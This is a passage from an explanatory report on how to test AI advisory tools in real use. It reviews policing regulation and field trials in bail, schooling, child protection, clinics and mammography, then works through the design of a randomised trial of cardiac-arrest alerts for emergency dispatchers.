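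Place-based forecasts mostly fall outside the ban because they assess places rather than people. An EU police force could therefore still use software like PredPol if it complied with other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination. The same reasoning would not apply to a system that used a person's address to predict whether that person would offend, because it would assess an individual.

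The UK has no equivalent ban, and Jorgensen and colleagues describe its approach as mainly voluntary. Central government departments must publish information about the algorithms they use, but police forces do not have to. Only two police entries had appeared in the public register as of 2025.

A 2024 White House policy required federal agencies to test AI tools that affect people's rights, including many used for predictive policing, under realistic conditions. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with a policy that still requires testing for high-impact uses. Neither policy binds state and local police, who do most US policing. In January 2024, seven members of Congress asked the Department of Justice to stop funding predictive policing until it could ensure that grant recipients would not use the systems in discriminatory ways. Such a condition could affect local forces,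 because federal grants had helped pay for the early programmes in Chicago, Los Angeles and Shreveport.

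## How should an AI adviser be tested in live use?

The best test is to turn the AI's advice on and off at random during ordinary work and compare an independently recorded outcome that matters to the people affected. Field trials outside policing show why the choice of outcome matters. In several of them, AI advice changed what professionals wrote or decided, but researchers detected no benefit to the people those professionals served. Other trials did find benefits.

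### Bail decisions in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person without a deposit or require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which the judge received a risk assessment for randomly chosen hearings. The assessment used the person's age and criminal record to score the risk of a missed court date or a new crime, and recommended release or cash bail.

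The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of the 943 hearings without the assessment and 75.5 percent of the 948 hearings with it. The advice had a small influence on the decisions but did not make them more accurate.

Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it. Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose 2,000 hearings are randomly split into 1,000 with the assessment and 1,000 without, and the two groups are alike. Without the assessment, the judge releases 700 people who then commit no crime, and with it, 720. The assessment has then prevented unnecessary bail for 20 people, even though nobody knows how many people in either group were safe to release.

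Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that following the recommendations automatically would have made decisions worse, mainly by imposing bail on more people who would not have offended. So the judge was sometimes right to ignore the advice. The trial covered only one judge, but *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

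### School drop-out warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores ranked students well. About 97 percent of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 percent of those rated high-risk.

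To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity, a quasi-experiment that compares cases just above and below a cut-off. Students close to the cut-off for the high-risk label are nearly alike, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off is probably due to the label. The researchers estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from a 2 percent decrease to a 12 percent increase.

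The result is probably unclear partly because the state did not tell schools what to do about a high score. It also kept no systematic record of what they did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The scores may also have added little to what schools could already know. Perdomo and colleagues argue that information about schools and districts alone would have identified an equally suitable group of students to help.

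### Child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found a clearer benefit in a Colorado county, where teams of about six social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. In a trial covering 4,681 children over 17 months, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in randomly chosen households. The score was based on the predicted risk that the child would enter foster care within two years.

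Among the 3,431 children with enough hospital follow-up, those whose teams could see the score had 29 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries. The published standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 6 to 51 percent fewer. Grimon and Mills decided to focus on these children after registering their analysis plan, but they report similar results when they include everyone.

The teams did not investigate more families, and they did not choose which families to investigate by score alone. The score summarised a family's history but left out the current allegation, which the social workers read. Their meeting notes suggest that they worked less on piecing together the history and focused more on the new information in the report.

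*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, that also found a benefit. When supervisors had a risk score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Later reports are a weaker measure of benefit than hospital visits, because moving a child to foster care could reduce reports about the home whether or not the move was good for the child.

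### Language models in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes with an OpenAI language model. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, where Penda randomly gave half the clinicians access. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

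Patients' own reports were less conclusive. Eight days later, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39 percent of patients answered the follow-up call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians between April and July 2025. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent for clinicians without it.

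Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians reversed the direction of the estimate, with the odds of failure now 23 percent lower with the tool. The 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment probably mattered so much because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while another had 24 and 329. Randomising clinicians separately within each clinic, as Penda did for the earlier study, makes such imbalances less likely.

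The trial was also designed to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2 to 1 percent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that, without the tool, a child who needed a specialist "would have just gone home". The tool may well help in cases like this without producing a detectable difference among nearly 10,000 patients.

A study in Nigeria suggests that reviewers who see only written notes can be too favourable to a language model. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading a model's feedback. A doctor examined and treated each patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was which.

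The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, and most found the feedback helpful. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results were mixed. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

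### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

A much larger trial in Sweden had a clearer result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the usual practice of having two radiologists read every scan. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomised 105,915 women, and the AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each scan.

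The main outcome was interval cancer, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026). This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. ecancer describes the result as a 12 percent reduction, but the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, so a rough 95 percent interval runs from 35 percent fewer cancers with AI to 18 percent more.

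Screening with AI also found a larger share of cancers, 80.5 percent against 73.8 percent, with the same specificity (the share of women without cancer who are correctly cleared), according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the interval cancer rate is the safer measure of benefit. Even if the system did not reduce interval cancers, it would be useful for saving radiologists' time, since interim results showed a 44 percent cut in their reading workload.

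### Why some trials found benefits

The trials with clearer benefits gave the advice to people who could act on it immediately. Radiologists could recall a woman for more tests, and social workers could send an investigator. Wisconsin's schools got warnings but had no agreed plan for responding to them, much like the commanders in Shreveport.

The quality of existing decisions also mattered. The Dane County judge was already more accurate than the recommendations, so following them more often could not help much. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's regular audits and feedback left less room for improvement. But advice can fail to help even when existing decisions are weak. The Nigerian health workers' first plans had serious shortcomings, and the model's feedback was about as likely to move their tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's choices as towards them.

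The choice of outcome measure also mattered. Both clinic tools commented on written notes, and the notes showed the clearest improvement. The Colorado and Swedish trials measured injuries and cancers, which an AI system cannot change by improving paperwork alone. These trials differed in many other ways, so none of these explanations is certain.

### An example: advice for emergency dispatchers

Suppose ten ambulance dispatch centres want to test an AI system that transcribes emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when a caller may be describing a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher decides whether to tell the caller to start chest compressions. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

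*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a similar system in Copenhagen. The system gave dispatchers no reasons for its alerts, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*. When it flagged a call, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of confirmed cardiac arrests with alerts and 90.5 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

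The Copenhagen trial's main outcome was dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* lists time to recognition and the rate of dispatcher-assisted resuscitation as secondary outcomes. Recognition is a risky main outcome because an alert could lead a dispatcher to record a suspected cardiac arrest without getting anyone to start compressions sooner.

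Survival matters most, but it would take too long to measure. If 10 percent of patients survive, detecting an increase to 11 percent would take almost 30,000 cardiac arrests, or more than seven years at ten centres that each handle 400 a year.

A good compromise is to measure the share of cardiac arrests in which someone starts compressions within three minutes of the call reaching the centre. Reviewers can time this from the call recording without knowing whether the dispatcher had alerts. The trial should use ambulance and hospital records to identify cardiac arrests, so that it includes those the AI missed. It should also include patients whom a bystander revived before the ambulance arrived, since these are some of the best results.

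Researchers should also set limits on harm before the trial begins. False alarms could send ambulances to the wrong calls and delay help for people with strokes or serious injuries.

### Start with a silent test

For the first three months, the centres should run a silent test on every call. The test measures accuracy and also reveals technical problems while they are still harmless. In Kenya, Korom and colleagues found that AI Consult slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so its advice sometimes came too late. Penda's engineers had to rework it after launch.

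Evaluators should compare the AI with the centres' existing practice, in which trained dispatchers follow a script. The silent test can also include a simple rule, such as flagging every call in which the patient is unconscious and not breathing normally. If the rule does about as well as the AI, the centres may not need the AI. The Los Angeles trial did not compare its algorithm with a similarly simple alternative, a map of the past year's crimes.

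The silent test also sets an upper limit on the benefit to expect. Suppose that in 15 percent of cardiac arrests, nobody started compressions within three minutes but the AI would have raised an alert early enough to help. Even if every such alert worked, the share of arrests with timely compressions would rise by only 15 percentage points. If a third worked, it would rise by 5 points.

### Dispatchers, shifts or centres?

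The trial could randomly assign alerts by dispatcher, shift or centre. The alerts can affect the comparison group in a different way under each design.

If half the dispatchers in a room have alerts, the others may overhear the alerts or learn from colleagues, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is. But a dispatcher who stays on the line to coach compressions leaves colleagues with more calls to answer. If those colleagues are in the control group, their results get worse and the benefit looks larger than it is. The same happens if both groups share ambulances and the alerts change who gets one first.

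Randomising shifts avoids most of this because the whole room either has alerts or does not. The main risk is that people who work both kinds of shift may carry over what they learn from the alerts or come to rely on them. Ambulances still busy at the end of one shift can also affect the next.

Randomising centres keeps nearly all of these effects separate, unless neighbouring centres share staff or ambulances. But ten centres are too few for a precise comparison, as were the six districts in the Shreveport experiment.

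The best choice here is to randomise whole weeks of shifts. At each centre, a random draw would decide which week in each pair has alerts. This balances the two conditions across seasons and centres, and staff switch less often than if the alerts changed every shift. Managers should fix staff rosters before the draw so that they cannot assign their best dispatchers based on which weeks have alerts.

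### How many calls?

Suppose someone currently starts compressions in time in 50 percent of cardiac arrests, and a rise to 55 percent is the smallest improvement worth paying for. If calls were independent, the trial would need about 1,560 cardiac arrests in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement.

Calls in the same week at the same centre are not fully independent, because they share staff and conditions. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect:

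$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + (7 - 1) \times 0.02 = 1.12$$

Here $m$ is the number of cardiac arrests per week at a centre, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between weeks. If recordings are missing for 10 percent of calls, the total becomes

$$\frac{2 \times 1{,}560 \times 1.12}{0.9} \approx 3{,}880$$

Ten centres with 400 cardiac arrests each would reach this in just under a year. The table shows what they could detect in a full year under each design, using the same $\rho$.

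| What chance assigns | Number of units | Usable cardiac arrests per unit | Minimum detectable improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | 300 | 12 | 5.2 points |
| Weeks at each centre | 520 | 7 | 4.9 points |
| Centres | 10 | 360 | 13 points |

Randomising dispatchers would be nearly as precise as randomising weeks, so spillover is the stronger reason to choose weeks. Dispatchers may also differ more in skill than assumed in the table, which would make randomising them less precise.

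The required sample grows quickly if dispatchers often ignore the alerts. If only a fifth of the useful alerts worked, instead of a third, the improvement would be 3 points, and the trial would need about 10,800 cardiac arrests, which would take nearly three years. The centres should make this calculation after the silent test, before committing to the trial.

### Logs of what dispatchers saw and did

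For each alert, the system should log the content, when the alert was ready, when it appeared on the screen, whether the dispatcher acknowledged it, and what the dispatcher did next. During weeks without alerts, the system should keep running and log the alerts it would have shown.

Penda did this in the 2025 study and found a problem in the first month. Clinicians with the tool left visits with an unresolved red alert only slightly less often than clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda responded with coaching and feedback, and the rate fell to 20 percent for clinicians with the tool while staying at about 40 percent for the others. The main study period included the coaching, so its results show the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. Dispatch centres that want similar results may need to pay for coaching as well as software.

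Researchers can also use logs to find mistakes in the trial itself. In the 2026 Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool, affecting 45 visits. If this happened at a dispatch centre, the intention-to-treat comparison should still count those calls in their assigned group.

A high rate of ignored alerts does not show whether the alerts or the people who ignored them were right. Agweyu and colleagues asked an expert panel to review 1,000 red alerts, and the panel judged 92 percent of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20 percent, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28 percent of cases. In Colorado, though, social workers who had the score correctly recognized that some high-scoring children were at low risk of harm. A panel should therefore review a random sample of the alerts that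 dispatchers followed and of those they ignored.

Researchers should base the main result on every confirmed cardiac arrest, not only on calls with an alert, because using the system can change which calls trigger one. In the 2025 Kenyan study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45 to 50 percent among the others. Visits with red alerts were therefore no longer comparable between the groups.

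### When the model changes during the trial

The simplest solution is to keep the same model version throughout the test. Agweyu and colleagues specified the model release and its settings, and controlled changes to the instructions that set off alerts. They still describe their result as a benchmark for that moment, because newer models may do better. A newer model would not necessarily stop clinicians from ignoring good advice.

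Freezing a version for a year is not always possible, since the vendor may have to fix a security flaw or withdraw an old model. In that case, the vendor should release updates only on planned dates, except in emergencies. Before each update, the centres should run the new version on stored calls and check how its alerts differ from the old version's. After the update, they should continue to assign weeks at random, so that each version has its own comparison group.

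A trial like this can show whether the system helped on average, but it cannot reliably show which version of the system was better. If an update came halfway through the year, the trial could detect an improvement from each version only if it were at least about 7 points. The two versions' effects would have to differ by about 10 points for the trial to detect the difference. Stored calls are better for comparing the versions' accuracy because both can run on exactly the same calls.

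The centres should also decide in advance how much the system can change before it counts as a new one. A small fix to the speech recognition might be acceptable, but if the vendor adds advice about strokes, the centres should start a new trial.

### When dispatchers learn or become reliant

Dispatchers may learn from the alerts which phrases suggest a cardiac arrest, and then do better in the weeks without them. Or they may come to wait for an alert and do worse when none appears. Either change would distort the trial. Suppose someone started compressions in time in 50 percent of cases before the trial:

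| What happens to dispatchers | Weeks with alerts | Weeks without alerts | Benefit in the trial | Improvement since before the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They learn from the alerts | 56% | 53% | 3 points | 6 points |
| They come to rely on the alerts | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 4 points |

A trial can therefore make a system look better by making people worse at working without it. To check for this, the centres should compare results from the weeks without alerts to those from the silent test, and look for changes as the trial goes on. Including a few extra centres that never see the alerts would help separate learning or reliance from other changes over the same period, though only roughly.

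If dispatchers do become reliant on the alerts, the 8-point figure is still useful as an estimate of how much worse things would get if the system failed. Centres could reduce that risk by having dispatchers regularly practise without the alerts.

Grimon and Mills looked for learning in Colorado and found no sign of it, so neither problem is inevitable. But their score gave social workers information about a family's past, whereas a dispatcher hears the same call that the AI analyzes and may pick up the cues more easily.

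### What the contract should say

The centres have the most bargaining power before they sign, so the contract should secure what the evaluators will need:

- The centres own complete logs, including silent alerts and version numbers, and keep them if the vendor closes or changes hands.
- The vendor gives notice of every update and keeps the trial version available until the trial ends, except for urgent safety fixes.
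- The evaluators may publish any result. The vendor gets 30 days to correct factual errors and protect trade secrets, but cannot block publication.
- People with no financial stake run the random draw, hold the outcome data and carry out the main analysis.
- The AI system has its own price, and the centres can cancel it without penalty if the trial misses the agreed benefit or exceeds a limit on harm.

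These terms are worth insisting on because HunchLab's log files were missing and because the police contract would have cost about the same with or without the AI.

Complete independence from the vendor is rarely practical, because its engineers may need to install the system and fix faults. OpenAI's role differed considerably between the two Kenyan studies. It funded the 2025 study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the later randomised trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda, so judging outcomes without knowing the groups was still a useful safeguard.

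### When randomising is impossible

Managers sometimes rule out randomising because they want every centre to have the system. If installing it everywhere will take months, they can draw lots for the order. Centres still waiting then serve as the comparison group, though researchers have to adjust for changes over time.

If the vendor has already switched the system on everywhere, researchers may be able to use the alert threshold for a regression discontinuity study like the one in Wisconsin. Suppose the system raises an alert whenever its score reaches 0.5. Researchers could compare cardiac arrests that scored just below 0.5 with those that scored just above. The method requires scores for calls without alerts, and it fails if something else changes at the threshold, such as the ambulance's priority.

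It also needs a lot of data. If only 200 of a year's cardiac arrests scored close enough to 0.5, with half on each side, the comparison could reliably detect only an improvement of about 20 points or more. It would provide little evidence about the clearest or the most doubtful calls, where alerts might have a different effect.

Researchers can also compare calls with and without alerts after adjusting for differences between them. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can work on such data, but like the matching in Chicago, it assumes that researchers have measured everything relevant. If dispatchers turn the system off when they are busy, calls without alerts will also get less attention from staff. A difference-in-differences comparison with similar centres that did not buy the system is often more convincing, provided results at both kinds of centre were moving in parallel beforehand.

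If live calls can't be compared fairly, dispatchers can work through recorded calls in a simulator. They could make a decision, see the alert and then revise it, as the Nigerian health workers did with their care plans. This would show whether the advice improves their judgement, but not whether callers would start compressions sooner.
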